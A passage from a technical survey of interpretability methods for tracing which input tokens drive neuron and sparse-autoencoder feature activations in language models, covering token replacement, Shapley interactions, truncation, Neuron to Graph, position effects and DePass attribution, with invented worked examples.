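Hase and colleagues compared the damage done by five ways of removing or replacing tokens, taking a smaller loss of accuracy as a sign of less damage. They trained BERT and RoBERTa classifiers from ten random seeds each, chose 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens at random, and applied each method to the same tokens. Blocking attention and inserting BERT's mask token reduced accuracy least. Replacing embeddings with zeros was up to 10.45 percentage points worse than the mask token, and deletion was up to 4.72 points worse than blocking attention. Averaging over BERT's fluent substitutes was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is odd if unnatural text is the only cause of damage.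 Part of the reason may be that a fluent substitute can reverse the meaning, as when "dull" replaces "great", and accuracy then falls even though the replacement has done no damage.

The good result for the mask token doesn't transfer easily to the models in which people usually study features. BERT and RoBERTa were trained with that token. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that left-to-right models have no trained equivalent and never learned to treat zeros or padding as missing information. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* uses a mask token with large language models and claims that this introduces no such artifacts, but that is doubtful for any model that wasn't trained with the token.

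Hase and colleagues address this problem by training the classifier on both intact and damaged copies of its inputs. This reduced the loss of accuracy on damaged text by up to 22.9 points and lowered accuracy on normal text by 0.7 points. It doesn't help check a feature of an existing model, because retraining the model may change the feature.

As a remedy, Kim and colleagues proposed averaging over BERT's substitutes for a word. In its favour, this method gave neutral words an average importance of 0.053, compared with 0.175 for padding. But Pham and colleagues later found that the main test behind the method also used BERT to replace words, which biased the result towards the method. On four other tests, they found no evidence that it works better than deleting the word. *Faithful and Robust Local Interpretability for Textual Predictions* (2023) cites a similar comparison in which BERT's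 substitutes made an explanation method ten times slower with no significant advantage.

One reason Pham and colleagues give is that deleting a single word barely reduces a classifier's accuracy, so a replacement word can restore little. When they used BERT to fill in the gaps of a method that removes about half the words at once, the explanations improved on tests that involve retraining the classifier. The objection therefore applies more to removing long stretches of text than to replacing one word. The choice of replacement also doesn't always matter much. *SyntaxShap* (2024) compared random words with blocked attention and found little difference on Mistral 7B, while random words did slightly worse on the older GPT-2.

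All of that evidence concerns model outputs, and features may be more sensitive to small changes in wording. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Concept Representations in Sparse Autoencoders*, had GPT-4.1-mini write 50 versions of an input, each with one word changed to a synonym, and compared the most active SAE features before and after. Across five SAEs for Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, the overlap was only 66% to 73%, even though the text was natural and meant nearly the same thing. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) also reports that changes in the set of active features don't match people's sense of how much the meaning has changed. However, when Li and colleagues tracked individual features, none of those chosen for having the highest activations switched off, and none of those chosen for having the lowest switched on.

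The easiest safeguard is a control that replaces a word that should be irrelevant, using the same kind of replacement, and measures how far the activation falls. If replacing "summer" with a padding token lowers the invented feature's activation from 8.0 to 6.4, then padding can lower it by 1.6 just by disrupting the sentence, and a fall of that size after padding another word is not evidence that the feature responds to that word. If replacing "summer" with "winter" leaves the activation at 7.9, real words are the better replacements for this feature.

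### When two neighbours share the work

Replacing one word at a time fails in a more basic way when either of two words provides the context a feature needs. For example, an invented feature fires on a place name if the text has already mentioned aviation. Its activation on "Paris" in "The pilot of the flight to Paris" is 8.0. Replacing only "pilot" lowers the activation to 7.8 and replacing only "flight" lowers it to 7.9, so their importances are 0.025 and about 0.01. Replacing both words lowers the activation to 0.3.

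The opposite case is a feature that needs two words at once. Suppose a feature fires at 8.0 on "tea" in "neither coffee nor tea". Its activation drops to 0.4 when "neither" is changed and to 0.2 when "nor" is changed, so the importances are 0.95 and 0.975. Each word alone appears to explain almost all of the activation, so the investigator is likely to describe the feature using whichever word they test first. A real feature in *From Input to Output* may be of this type. It had zero activation on every token in an initial scan of the vocabulary, and fired only when the context included "Despite".

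If the words contributed independently and nothing else mattered, their importances would add up to about 1, so a sum far from 1 is a quick warning sign. The aviation words add up to 0.04 and the "neither" and "nor" pair to 1.9. A low sum can also mean that the feature tracks the general topic, which is the same situation except that more than two words can substitute for one another.

To settle it, replace the words together as well as separately. The interaction between words i and j is

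J_ij = a − a_i − a_j + a_ij

where a_ij is the activation with both replaced. This is zero if the two contributions simply add up, negative if either word can stand in for the other, and positive if the feature needs both.

A more general approach uses Shapley values, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the winnings of a game among players who cooperate. Applied to text, the method begins with all the words replaced and restores them one by one, recording how much the activation rises at each step. A word's Shapley value is its average rise over every possible order. For two words this comes to

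φ_i = ½(a − a_i) + ½(a_j − a_ij)

The first bracket is the rise when word i comes back last, and the second is the rise when it comes back first. With the invented numbers:

| | Either word is enough ("pilot", "flight") | Both are needed ("neither", "nor") |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing replaced | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| First word replaced | 7.8 | 0.4 |
| Second word replaced | 7.9 | 0.2 |
| Both replaced | 0.3 | 0.1 |
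| Interaction | −7.4 | 7.5 |
| Shapley value, first word | 3.9 | 3.85 |
| Shapley value, second word | 3.8 | 4.05 |

The Shapley values identify "pilot" and "flight", which single replacements missed. But they are almost the same in both columns, so they don't show whether the feature needs one of the words or both. *InstaSHAP* (2025) distinguishes the two situations as redundant and synergistic interactions, and explains how Shapley values divide the shared effect in each. Anyone who reports Shapley values for a feature should report the interactions too.

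The number of runs rises steeply when words are replaced in combination. For a passage of 32 tokens, single replacements take 32 runs. Testing every pair takes another 496, or 49,600 with ten substitutes per word. Computing exact Shapley values requires every combination of replaced and intact words, which is 2^32, or about 4.3 billion runs. Hase and colleagues faced the same growth when searching for the most important words, and could check every combination only for texts of about ten tokens or fewer. Sampling 100 random orders of the 32 tokens gives an estimate in 3,200 runs. But most of those runs use text with many words missing, where the objection about damaged text is strongest.

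Grouping words into fewer parts is usually better. "Flew to" can count as one part and "last summer" as another. Four parts give only 16 combinations, so an investigator can read every sentence to check that it makes sense.

### The cut-off in sparse autoencoders

SAE features have a further complication. The raw value w · x + b counts as an activation only if it passes a cut-off, which for ReLU is zero. The SAEs that Li and colleagues used for Gemma 2 are of a type called JumpReLU, in which each feature has its own learned cut-off θ:

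f = z if z > θ, and 0 otherwise, where z = w · x + b

Suppose the cut-off is 2.0, the raw value is 2.3, and replacing a neighbour lowers the raw value to 1.9. The feature's activation falls from 2.3 to 0, so the neighbour's importance is 1, the highest score a word can get by switching a feature off. But the neighbour supplied only 0.4 of the 2.3. Calculated from the raw values, its importance is 1 − 1.9/2.3, or 0.17.

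The cut-off can also make two words appear to interact when they don't. If a second neighbour supplies 0.5, replacing it leaves a raw value of 1.8, and replacing both leaves 1.4. The contributions add up, so the interaction calculated from the raw values is 2.3 − 1.9 − 1.8 + 1.4 = 0. After the cut-off, the same calculation gives 2.3 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2.3, so the feature seems to need both words.

In some SAEs, the cut-off depends on the values of other features. A TopK SAE, the type Li and colleagues used for Llama 3, keeps a fixed number of the largest values and sets the rest to zero. Replacing a word can therefore switch a feature off without changing its raw value, by raising the values of other features. BatchTopK, which *Beyond Token Scale* (2026) uses, selects the largest values across a whole batch of inputs, so during training the other texts in the batch can also affect whether a feature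 stays on.

This may explain part of what Li and colleagues saw when they swapped in synonyms. The strongest features stayed on while about 30% of the list changed, as one would expect if most of the changes came from features close to the cut-off.

This is easy to fix by reporting the raw value, which the computation already produces, before and after each replacement, along with the cut-off. The difference between the two raw values is safer than their ratio, because the ratio depends on the constant b, which has nothing to do with the text. The activation after the cut-off still belongs in the report, since a monitor built on the feature would use it, and in this passage the neighbour's 0.4 determined whether the feature fired. But that doesn't justify a description that names the neighbour as the main cause. A passage with a raw value of 8.0 is a much better test of that description,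 because a loss of 0.4 there will reduce the activation by 0.4 without stopping the feature from firing.

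## Shortening and shifting the window of text

Before replacing words one at a time, it helps to know how much of the passage matters, because each replacement takes a separate run of the model and a feature's top passages can be a thousand tokens long. Truncation tests this by giving the model only a window of text that ends at the firing token and measuring how much of the activation remains.

### Adding earlier text until the feature fires

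Truncation begins with a window that contains only the firing token. The investigator measures the activation there, adds the token before it, measures again, and keeps going until the activation reaches half its value in the full passage. Text after the firing token makes no difference in a left-to-right model, so the investigator can discard it at the start. If a(s) is the activation on the firing token when the window begins at token s, the procedure stops at the largest s for which

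a(s) / a(1) ≥ 0.5

where a(1) is the activation with the full passage.

For example, suppose an invented feature has an activation of 8.0 on "Paris" in "The pilot kissed his wife and flew to Paris".

| Window | Activation on "Paris" | Share of full value |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.5 | 6% |
| "to Paris" | 0.7 | 9% |
| "flew to Paris" | 4.6 (stop) | 58% |
| "kissed his wife and flew to Paris" | 4.8 | 60% |
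| "pilot kissed his wife and flew to Paris" | 7.9 | 99% |

The rule stops at "flew to Paris", because 4.6 is more than half of 8.0. Someone who follows it will conclude that the feature fires on whatever comes after "flew to" and will miss that "pilot" adds another 3.1.

A higher threshold, such as 90%, would help here because the window would grow until it included "pilot". But a word further to the left can also lower the activation, and a rule that stops at the first window that reaches the threshold will miss that word. It is safer to continue to the beginning of the passage and keep every measurement. For a passage of 32 tokens, that takes 32 runs, the same number as replacing each token once.

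Truncation has an advantage over single replacements when either of two words is enough to activate the feature. In "The pilot of the flight to Paris", replacing only "pilot" or only "flight" barely changed the activation, so both looked unimportant. A window that grows from the right contains neither word at first, and the activation should jump when "flight" is added. The half rule then stops the window before it reaches "pilot", so this method finds enough text to activate the feature but attributes the activation to "flight" alone.

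The shortened text is also less strange than text with a padding token in the middle. It often starts mid-sentence, but so do many of the passages that developers cut from long documents to train a model.

### Neuron to Graph

Foote and colleagues combined truncation with three other steps in Neuron to Graph (N2G), a system that summarises each neuron as a small graph of words. Neuroscope lists the 20 training passages on which each neuron fired most strongly, and they gave N2G ten of these per neuron.

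N2G first shortens each passage with the half rule. It then replaces each remaining token with a padding token to compute the token's importance, as in the previous section. Next, it masks each important token before the firing token and uses DistilBERT, a smaller and faster version of BERT, to suggest likely substitutes. N2G keeps a substitute if the activation stays above half its value in the shortened passage. BERT tends to suggest words similar to the original, which is useful here because the aim is to find other words that work equally well, though it is a weakness when testing whether a word matters.

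In the last step, N2G builds a graph that stores every passage as a path, starting at the firing token and running backwards through the text. Important tokens on the path match only the same token, while unimportant ones become blanks that match any token. The end of the path records how strongly the neuron fired, as a share of its highest activation in the training data. To predict the neuron's activity on new text, N2G starts at each token and works backwards. If the tokens match a complete path, it predicts the recorded activation, and otherwise zero.

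For display, N2G leaves out the blanks and merges repeated words. One graph shows a neuron that fires on "except" after any of several other words. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same graph as firing on "everyone" with "except" as the context, so a firing token and its neighbour are evidently easy to swap even with the graph at hand. Another graph has three separate pieces, for a Dutch phrase, an English one and a Swedish one. Seeing the pieces separately is useful because a single description of that neuron would have to be based on something they share.

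Later steps cannot correct a mistake made in the first. If truncation removes "pilot", neither the padding token nor DistilBERT can restore it. The two thresholds also compound. The shortened passage needs only half of the original activation, and a substitute needs only half of what remains, so a word can enter the graph with little more than a quarter of the original activation. In the invented example, the threshold for a substitute would be 2.3, which is 29% of the original 8.0.

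Anyone who reimplements N2G should also know that the longer paper appears to print the importance formula upside down:

α = 1 − (original activation) / (activation after replacement)

Suppose that replacing "flew" lowers the activation from 8.0 to 1.0. The printed formula gives an importance of −7, although according to the surrounding text, such a token provides necessary context and N2G selects tokens with high values. The earlier, shorter version by Foote and colleagues divides the activation after replacement by the original one and subtracts the result from 1. This gives 0.875, which agrees with that description. The earlier version also sets the threshold for an important token at 0.75. With the printed formula, which inverts the ratio, a token could pass this threshold only if replacing it more than quadrupled the activation.

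### How well the graphs predict firing

Foote and colleagues built a graph for every neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer, which took about 48 hours on one graphics processor. They tested each graph on the ten top passages that N2G had not used, and counted a neuron as firing on a token if its activation was above half its maximum.

They compared the graphs with two simpler predictors built from the same ten passages. One is the context-free token lookup from the first section. The other stores each token with the five before it and predicts firing only if all six match. The table shows the average F1 scores.

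| Layer | N2G | Token lookup | Lookup with five earlier tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 0.28 |

N2G did best in every layer, so its choice of context words is informative. But its precision fell from 0.67 in layer 0 to 0.38 in layer 5, the last layer, where more than 60% of the firings it predicted did not happen. Its recall fell less, from 0.84 to 0.68. A graph that leaves out part of the necessary context would make this kind of mistake, for example by predicting a firing in a passage that contains "flew to" but not "pilot", so stopping at half the activation may be part of the problem. Foote and colleagues attribute the decline to the more abstract concepts in later layers, which ten passages and exact word matches cover poorly.

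The lookup with five earlier tokens has the opposite weakness. In layer 0 its precision was 0.97, but it found only 13% of the firings, because the same sequence of six tokens rarely recurs. In the last layer it found 26%. Foote and colleagues attribute this increase to later neurons needing longer and more specific context. That is a little puzzling, since a neuron that needs more than five earlier tokens should be harder for this lookup to predict. Perhaps the top passages of later neurons contain more repeated boilerplate.

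These scores are probably higher than N2G would get elsewhere. The test passages come from the same top-20 lists as its training passages, so they don't show how often a graph fires by mistake on ordinary text. The model also uses the SoLU activation function, which discourages many neurons in a layer from firing at once and tends to make each neuron easier to describe.

### How much earlier text a neuron needs

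Foote and colleagues plotted each neuron's activation against the length of the window and called the resulting curve an activation trajectory. They then averaged the trajectories of 100 neurons from each layer. The average activation fell in every layer as they removed earlier tokens, but it fell more gradually in later layers. Neurons in later layers need much more text than neurons in early layers, which get most of their activation from the last few tokens.

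The smooth averages hide the distinct jumps in a typical neuron's activation, which occur when the window reaches a word that matters. One neuron in layer 4 fires in text about reptiles. Its trajectories are identical over the five tokens of "category: reptiles", all of which are important. The activation then jumps when the window reaches "idae", the ending of scientific family names such as Gekkonidae (geckos). The position of this jump varies because the distance to "idae" differs between passages.

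An investigator who looks only at the words nearest to the firing token would misread this neuron, because "category: reptiles" is an obvious description and "idae" may be far away. The graph is drawn with "idae" leading directly to "category: reptiles", but the stored path keeps every skipped token as a separate blank. A path learned with "idae" 12 tokens back therefore fails to match a passage where it is 13 tokens back.

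Methods that fix the window in advance can also miss part of the cause. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2023) treats the n tokens ending where a neuron fires as the sequence that triggered it, and counts how many such sequences cover 95% of the neuron's activations. A short sequence may well contain the whole cause in early layers, but it often won't in deeper ones. In *ADAG*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced neuron activations in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct back to the input and found that eight preceding tokens were enough only in the first three layers.

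SAE features can depend on distant text too. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) cut their example passages to ten tokens on either side of the token that activated the feature. Many features no longer fired on their own shortened examples, so the researchers kept only features that still fired on at least 90% of their examples. This excluded 35% of features on average for SAEs with 4,000 to 65,000 features. For the Gemma Scope SAEs, which Google trained on its Gemma 2 models, it excluded 51% at 65,000 features and 79% at a million.

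Those percentages overstate the need for long context. Tian and colleagues also dropped features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens of text, and the 79% seems to count those features, because only 2,061 of 10,000 sampled features passed both filters. The Gemma Scope SAEs also have JumpReLU cut-offs, so losing a little context can turn off a feature that was barely active. Still, ten earlier tokens are clearly too few for many features, and if a describing model is given only short excerpts, they may leave out the words that make those features fire.

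### N2G on sparse autoencoder features

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, adapted N2G to SAE features in GPT-2 small to catch overly broad descriptions without using much compute. They mention a neuron from OpenAI's earlier work that fires at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop". The description "stop" gets a high simulation score, even though it also covers every other use of the word. Truncating the text to "stop" would probably reveal the error, since the neuron should barely activate on that word alone.

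One study shortened each example to the shortest ending that kept at least half of the feature's activation. It then replaced each position in that ending with a padding token, and made the position a blank in the pattern if the feature still fired. It built the patterns from up to 16 randomly chosen activations, which reduces the bias from looking only at the strongest ones, and measured recall on another 16.

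Results varied a lot between features. One pattern had a precision of 0.97 and a recall of 0.56, while another had a precision of 0.06 and a recall of 0.05. Patterns from TopK SAEs had more than 1.5 times the recall of those from comparable ReLU SAEs, and only slightly lower precision. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that N2G can capture only very simple patterns, so a low score may reflect that limit rather than an incoherent feature.

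Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation*, applied N2G to an SAE whose features describe whole steps in a chain of reasoning. They trained three versions with progressively tighter limits on total feature activity. F1 fell from 79% to 61% to 53% on grade-school mathematics, and from 76% to 48% to 37% on computer code. They suggest that a tight limit forces several concepts into one feature. A second mathematics dataset fits this explanation less well, because F1 fell from 73% to 57% but rose to 64% under the tightest limit. These features take their value from the last position of a step, so where a feature fires does not indicate what caused it, and the pattern has to come entirely from the surrounding words.

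### The first position behaves abnormally

Truncating the window to only "Paris" makes that word the first thing the model receives, and models treat the first position differently from all the others. The attention mask lets the first token attend only to itself. The first position also often becomes an attention sink, whatever token it holds, and in many models the internal state there is far larger than anywhere else. A feature can therefore have an unusually high activation at the first position, or none at all, for reasons unrelated to the word.

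Many models begin every text with a special start token. Arora and colleagues found that in the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, most of a neuron's activation traced back to this token. They suspect a link with attention sinks and leave the token out of their other analyses. A window without the start token lacks an input that these neurons normally receive, and has an ordinary word in the first position instead.

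This can spoil a check. Suppose a feature responds only to city names and has an activation of 8.0 in the full passage.

| Window | Without start token | With start token |
|---|---|---|
| "Paris" | 0.3 | 7.5 |
| "to Paris" | 7.6 | 7.8 |
| "flew to Paris" | 7.9 | 7.9 |

Without the start token, the activation jumps when "to" enters the window because "Paris" is no longer in the first position. Any other word in its place would have had the same effect, so "to" isn't necessary, although it appears to be.

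The first position can still distort the result after the firing token has moved out of it. In each longer window, the leftmost word has the abnormal state instead, and attention may copy something misleading from it to the firing token. For a feature that depends on "flew", the activation might stay low for "flew to Paris" and rise only for "and flew to Paris". The investigator would then attribute the rise to "and" rather than "flew".

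The remedy is to put the start token in front of every window, as in the run on the full passage. The token should also stay in place during replacement tests, and the results should exclude activations at its position. If a model has no start token, a short neutral sentence in front of every window has much the same effect, as long as the feature doesn't activate on it. A quick control is to run a few unrelated words, each alone after the start token. If "turnip" and "safety" activate the supposed city feature as strongly as "Paris" does, the position is still affecting the result.

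### Three ways to shift the text

Truncating text from the start of the window removes context and also moves the firing token closer to the beginning. Three separate tests can tell these effects apart.

One test moves the start of the window while the firing token stays in place in the document. An investigator might begin the window 100, 50, 20 and 10 tokens before "Paris". An activation trajectory is the same test done one token at a time. If the activation hardly changes, neither the removed text nor the firing token's position in the window mattered. If it drops when the window loses a particular word, that word is probably a cause, and a replacement test can confirm it. A slow decline with no clear jumps suggests that the feature tracks the general topic or depends on position. To decide between these, the investigator can replace the removed tokens with the same number of neutral ones.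 This keeps the firing token at its original position, so any remaining decline suggests that the lost text mattered.

The second test moves the whole phrase to a later position. The investigator places "She flew to Paris" after the start token, then after 10 and 50 tokens of neutral text, such as a description of a kitchen. In an invented example, activations of 7.9, 7.8 and 7.5 would mean that position hardly matters. (A slight fall is normal because attention is spread over more tokens.) Activations of 7.9, 3.1 and 0.2 would suggest that the feature fires only near the beginning of a text. *Neurons in Large Language Models: Dead, N-gram, Positional* describes neurons whose activation depends on position. The neutral text might also suppress the feature, so the test needs several different texts.

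Gao and colleagues included a small version of this test in their N2G patterns. To decide whether a pattern should depend on absolute position, they inserted one padding token at the beginning and checked whether it made a difference. This matters for GPT-2, which learns a separate vector for every position. But one token is such a small shift that a feature that fires only within the first 50 positions would usually pass. A feature that is sensitive to padding tokens could also fail even though position is irrelevant to it.

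The third test, a constructed one, widens the gap between the neighbour and the claimed pattern. The investigator inserts 1, 2, 4 or 8 tokens between "flew to" and "Paris" and records the activation on "Paris" each time. The table gives invented results for three features, assuming each inserted word is one token.

| Gap | Sentence | Needs the exact phrase | Needs "flew" close by | Needs "flew" anywhere earlier |
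|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "She flew to Paris" | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| 1 | "She flew to rainy Paris" | 1.2 | 7.6 | 7.9 |
| 2 | "She flew to cold rainy Paris" | 1.0 | 6.8 | 7.9 |
| 4 | "She flew to cold and very rainy Paris" | 1.0 | 4.1 | 7.7 |
| 8 | "She flew to what was by then a cold and rainy Paris" | 1.1 | 1.5 | 7.6 |

A feature that responds to the city alone would also stay near 8.0 in every row. For this reason, each sentence needs a partner in which "referred" replaces "flew". If a_g is the activation with a gap of g tokens, and b_g is the activation in the partner sentence, the neighbour's effect at that distance is

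D_g = a_g − b_g

D_g is close to zero at every gap for the city feature, but stays high for a feature that needs "flew" somewhere earlier in the text. The inserted words may themselves activate or suppress the feature, and the partner sentences also cancel out much of this effect.

Inserting eight tokens between "flew to" and "Paris" can lower the activation on "Paris" for two reasons other than the longer gap. If the feature fires on whatever comes right after "flew to", the activation may have moved to another word, such as "rainy". The insertion also moves "Paris" eight places to the right. If putting the same eight tokens before "She" lowers the activation by the same amount, the gap isn't the cause.

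### The offset check

All three tests change the text. The offset check, which is also constructed, works on recorded activations and needs no new runs. Its purpose is to find out where a feature fires relative to the pattern in its description. The investigator marks the position of the pattern wherever it occurs in a sample of text, and averages the activation at that position and at the three positions on either side:

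A(d) = (1/n) Σ a(p_i + d), for d = −3, …, +3

Here p_i is the position of the i-th occurrence, n is the number of occurrences, and d is the offset. For a pattern of several tokens, p_i is the position of the last token. An offset of +1 refers to the token after the pattern, and −1 refers to the token before it.

The table shows made-up averages for a sample of ordinary text. The first two rows are for the feature that fires on the noun after "flew to", and the third is for the feature that fires just before "your".

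| Marked pattern | −3 | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City names | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| "flew to" | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 6.4 | 1.6 | 0.3 |
| "your" | 0.3 | 0.4 | 5.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A peak at 0 means that the feature fires on the pattern itself. A correct description of the firing token produces this peak, but so does a description that names the firing token when a neighbouring token is the cause. The height of the peak helps to tell the two apart. The peak for "city names" is only 1.4, because most cities in ordinary text don't follow "flew to". In the feature's top passages every city does, so a sample of only those passages would give a peak close to 8.0 and make "city names" look correct. The sample therefore has to include ordinary text.

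A peak at a positive offset means the feature fires after the pattern, so the pattern could be the cause. Fuzzing penalises descriptions such as "the phrase 'flew to'" as failed predictions, but the offset check shows a strong response one place to the right. The smaller value at +2 comes from phrases like "flew to the coast", where the noun is one place further on. A positive peak alone doesn't prove the pattern is the cause, since the feature may be responding to something else that usually appears beside it. Replacing "flew" would test that.

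If the peak is at a negative offset, the feature fires before the pattern, so the pattern can't be the cause. Either the feature helps the model predict the pattern, or earlier text makes both the activation and the pattern likely. For "your", the next step is to look at the words before the firing token.

If all seven averages are similar and well above the feature's usual level, the feature probably responds to the topic of the passage. If they are all low, the feature may be unrelated to the pattern, or it may activate more than three tokens away from it. For example, a check of only three positions on either side would miss the link between "growing" and "mouth" in "growing grim about the mouth".

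## Tracing activation back to the input tokens

Replacing words and shortening the window both change the text, and each change requires another run of the model. Input attribution keeps the text unchanged and divides the feature's activation among the input tokens. Each token's score is the amount of activation that came from it. In the invented example of "She flew to Paris", the material copied from "flew to" contributed 7.2 and the embedding of "Paris" contributed 0.3. The constant, −0.5, belongs to no token. An attribution method tries to recover these contributions from a real model, where many layers have mixed them together.

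### Input times gradient

The quickest method uses the gradient, which measures how much the activation would change if a token's embedding changed by a tiny amount. The score for token k is its embedding multiplied by the gradient:

A_k = Σ_d x_{k,d} · ∂a/∂x_{k,d}

Here, a is the activation on the firing token, x_{k,d} is the d-th number in the embedding of token k, and the sum runs over all the numbers in that embedding. One backward pass through the model produces the gradients for every token.

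A gradient without the multiplication measures sensitivity rather than contribution. Suppose an activation equals 0.1p + 2q, where p is 70 and comes from "flew", and q is 0.1 and comes from "Paris". "Flew" contributes 7.0 to the activation and "Paris" only 0.2, but the gradients are 0.1 and 2, which make "Paris" look twenty times as important.

*A Monosemantic Attribution Framework for Stable Interpretability in Clinical Neuroscience* (Mamalakis, Azevedo and colleagues, 2026) traces SAE features back to the input of a BERT-type model with a formula that has this problem. The formula multiplies the feature's gradient with respect to the internal state by the state's gradient with respect to the input, and weights the result by the feature's importance. For a single feature, that is just the plain gradient. Mamalakis and colleagues also report that different attribution methods give very different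 results, and they train another network to combine six of them. A combination may be more stable, but it can't recover a cause that all six methods miss.

Input times gradient can mislead too, because a gradient describes only tiny changes. For example, a neuron's output might rise with its input until the output reaches 1, then stay there. If "pilot" and "flight" each supply an input of 2, the total of 4 is far past the point where the output stops rising. A tiny change to either input has no effect, so both gradients are zero and both words score zero, even though the neuron would switch off without them.

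Integrated gradients, a common refinement, averages the gradient along a path from a blank input to the real one. It can still give strange results. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) lists its scores for the prediction "Paris" after "The capital of France is", where "capital" gets 0.84 and "France" gets 0.00. In another prompt, which lists fruits with their colours and ends in "apple:", the colon after "banana" gets 0.98 of the credit for the prediction "red".

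Arora and colleagues avoid the zero gradients by changing the backward pass. They treat each nonlinear step as multiplication by a constant, the ratio of the step's output to its input on that passage. In the invented case the ratio is 1/4, so "pilot" and "flight" each get 2 × 1/4 = 0.5, and the scores add up to the neuron's output. They also halve the gradient wherever the model multiplies two quantities. Otherwise a product such as 2 × 3 would count twice, because input times gradient gives 2 × 3 for the first factor and 3 × 2 for the second.

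### DePass: splitting the internal state

The method that Hong and colleagues propose, DePass, works forwards instead. It splits the state at every position into one part for each input token and passes all the parts through the model side by side:

x_i = Σ_m x_{i,m}

Here x_i is the state at position i, and x_{i,m} is the part of it that came from token m. Before the first layer, only the "Paris" part of the state at "Paris" is nonzero.

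Attention is easy to split if its weights stay fixed, so DePass takes the weights from an ordinary run on the same passage and applies them to each part separately. If a head at "Paris" put a weight of 0.6 on "flew", DePass multiplies what the head extracts from the "flew" part of the state at "flew" by 0.6 and adds the result to the "flew" part at "Paris". The model also divides each state by a measure of its size before attention and before the MLP, and DePass divides all of that state's parts by the same number.

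The MLP is harder, because a neuron's response to a sum is not the sum of its responses to the parts. DePass keeps each neuron's activation from the ordinary run and shares it out. The neuron's input weights give each part a score s_m, and the part's share is

α_m = exp(s_m) / Σ_n exp(s_n)

Each part receives that share of everything the neuron adds to the state.

When the parts reach the feature's layer, the last step is to project them on the feature's direction. For an SAE feature with weights w, token m contributes

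c_m = w · x_{i,m}

These contributions add up exactly to w · x. Adding the constant b gives the raw value, before any cut-off.

An exact sum doesn't guarantee that each token's share is right. Suppose "flew" has a score of 2 for some neuron and every other token has a score of 0. "Flew" gets 79% of the neuron's output in a passage of three tokens but only 19% in a passage of 32, with the rest going to tokens that contributed nothing. A rule that divided the output in proportion to the scores would also produce an exact sum, but it would give "flew" all of the output in both passages.

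Hong and colleagues acknowledge that their rule is a heuristic, and they tested it against a proportional rule. They removed the 10% of tokens that each rule scored highest from factual prompts and measured the relative change in the probability of the right answer. The average change was 80.8% with their rule and 59.4% with the proportional one, so their rule was better at finding the words that mattered. But the prompts were short, such as "Audible.com is owned by", so this is weak evidence that the rule works on passages of a hundred tokens.

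The scores also depend on how tokens are grouped. In "Catalonia belongs to the continent of", the tokens "Catal" and "onia" score 6.16 and 1.27, or 7.43 together. If DePass treats "Catalonia" as a single part from the start, it scores 6.38 and the difference goes to other words. An investigator therefore needs to group tokens the same way in every passage they compare.

Applied literally, the formula also gives a share to tokens after the firing token, although they can't affect the activation. This happens because their parts are zero and exp(0) is 1. Cutting the text off after the firing token fixes this. It also saves memory, because DePass needs a part for every pair of positions, which comes to about 4 billion numbers for 1,000 tokens and a state of 4,096 numbers.

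### Three features traced to their source words

Hong and colleagues applied DePass to three SAE features in Llama 3.1 8B, using one short prompt for each. Two of the features are at layer 31, the last layer, and the third, an economic feature, is at layer 25. The feature labels come from Neuronpedia.

| Feature's label | Firing token | Activation | Largest source | Firing token's own score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
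| Climate change and its impacts | "climate" | 35.25 | "climate", 26.88 | 26.88 |
| | "change" | 15.69 | "climate", 16.50 | 0.56 |
| | "environmental" | 7.47 | "climate", 9.44 | −0.66 |
| Simplicity in various contexts | "yet" | 7.41 | "simple", 5.84 | 1.20 |
| | a comma | 3.53 | "simple", 1.70 | not listed |
| Economic topics | "economic" | 15.06 | "economics", 5.94 | 4.91 |
| | "and" | 7.34 | "economics", 4.75 | not listed |

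In the row for "environmental", the word itself slightly lowered the activation, according to DePass. The score for "climate", 21 tokens earlier, was larger than the whole activation, which is possible because other scores are negative. A describing model that saw "environmental" marked would naturally take it as an example of what the feature responds to, and an excerpt of ten tokens on either side would leave out "climate".

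The simplicity feature is a plainer example. It fires on "yet" in "a simple yet trendy breakfast option" and on the comma after "option". Neither token has much to do with simplicity, but the largest source of the activation in both cases is "simple". The label describes the cause correctly, but a fuzzing judge relying on it would have no reason to expect the feature to fire on a comma.

The economic feature is less one-sided. At "economic", the word itself scores almost as high as "economics" at the start of the prompt, so both may contribute to the activation.

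These are case studies of a few chosen tokens, and Hong and colleagues did not follow them up by changing the words. The scores imply an easily tested prediction. Subtracting 9.44 from 7.47 leaves a negative number, so replacing "climate" with a word like "traffic" should switch the feature off at "environmental". It may not, because the model would compute new attention weights and neuron activations.

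In their closest test of a direction inside the model, Hong and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a direction in the internal state, to detect untruthful content. They then gave models a false statement followed by a question about it. An existing method, TACS, removes the tokens at which the untruthful direction is active. Hong and colleagues instead used DePass to find the tokens that the activity came from, and removed the same number of those. On one dataset, Llama 2 7B answered 57.5% of questions correctly without the false statement and 10.2% with it. Removing tokens raised accuracy to 25.7% with TACS and 43.1% with DePass.

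DePass did better in ten of twelve combinations of model and dataset. The exceptions were both Qwen2 models on a multiple-choice test. This supports the idea that a direction is often active at one place in the text because of tokens at another. However, a probe's direction is not an SAE feature, and the test measured answers rather than activations.

### Nearby and distant causes

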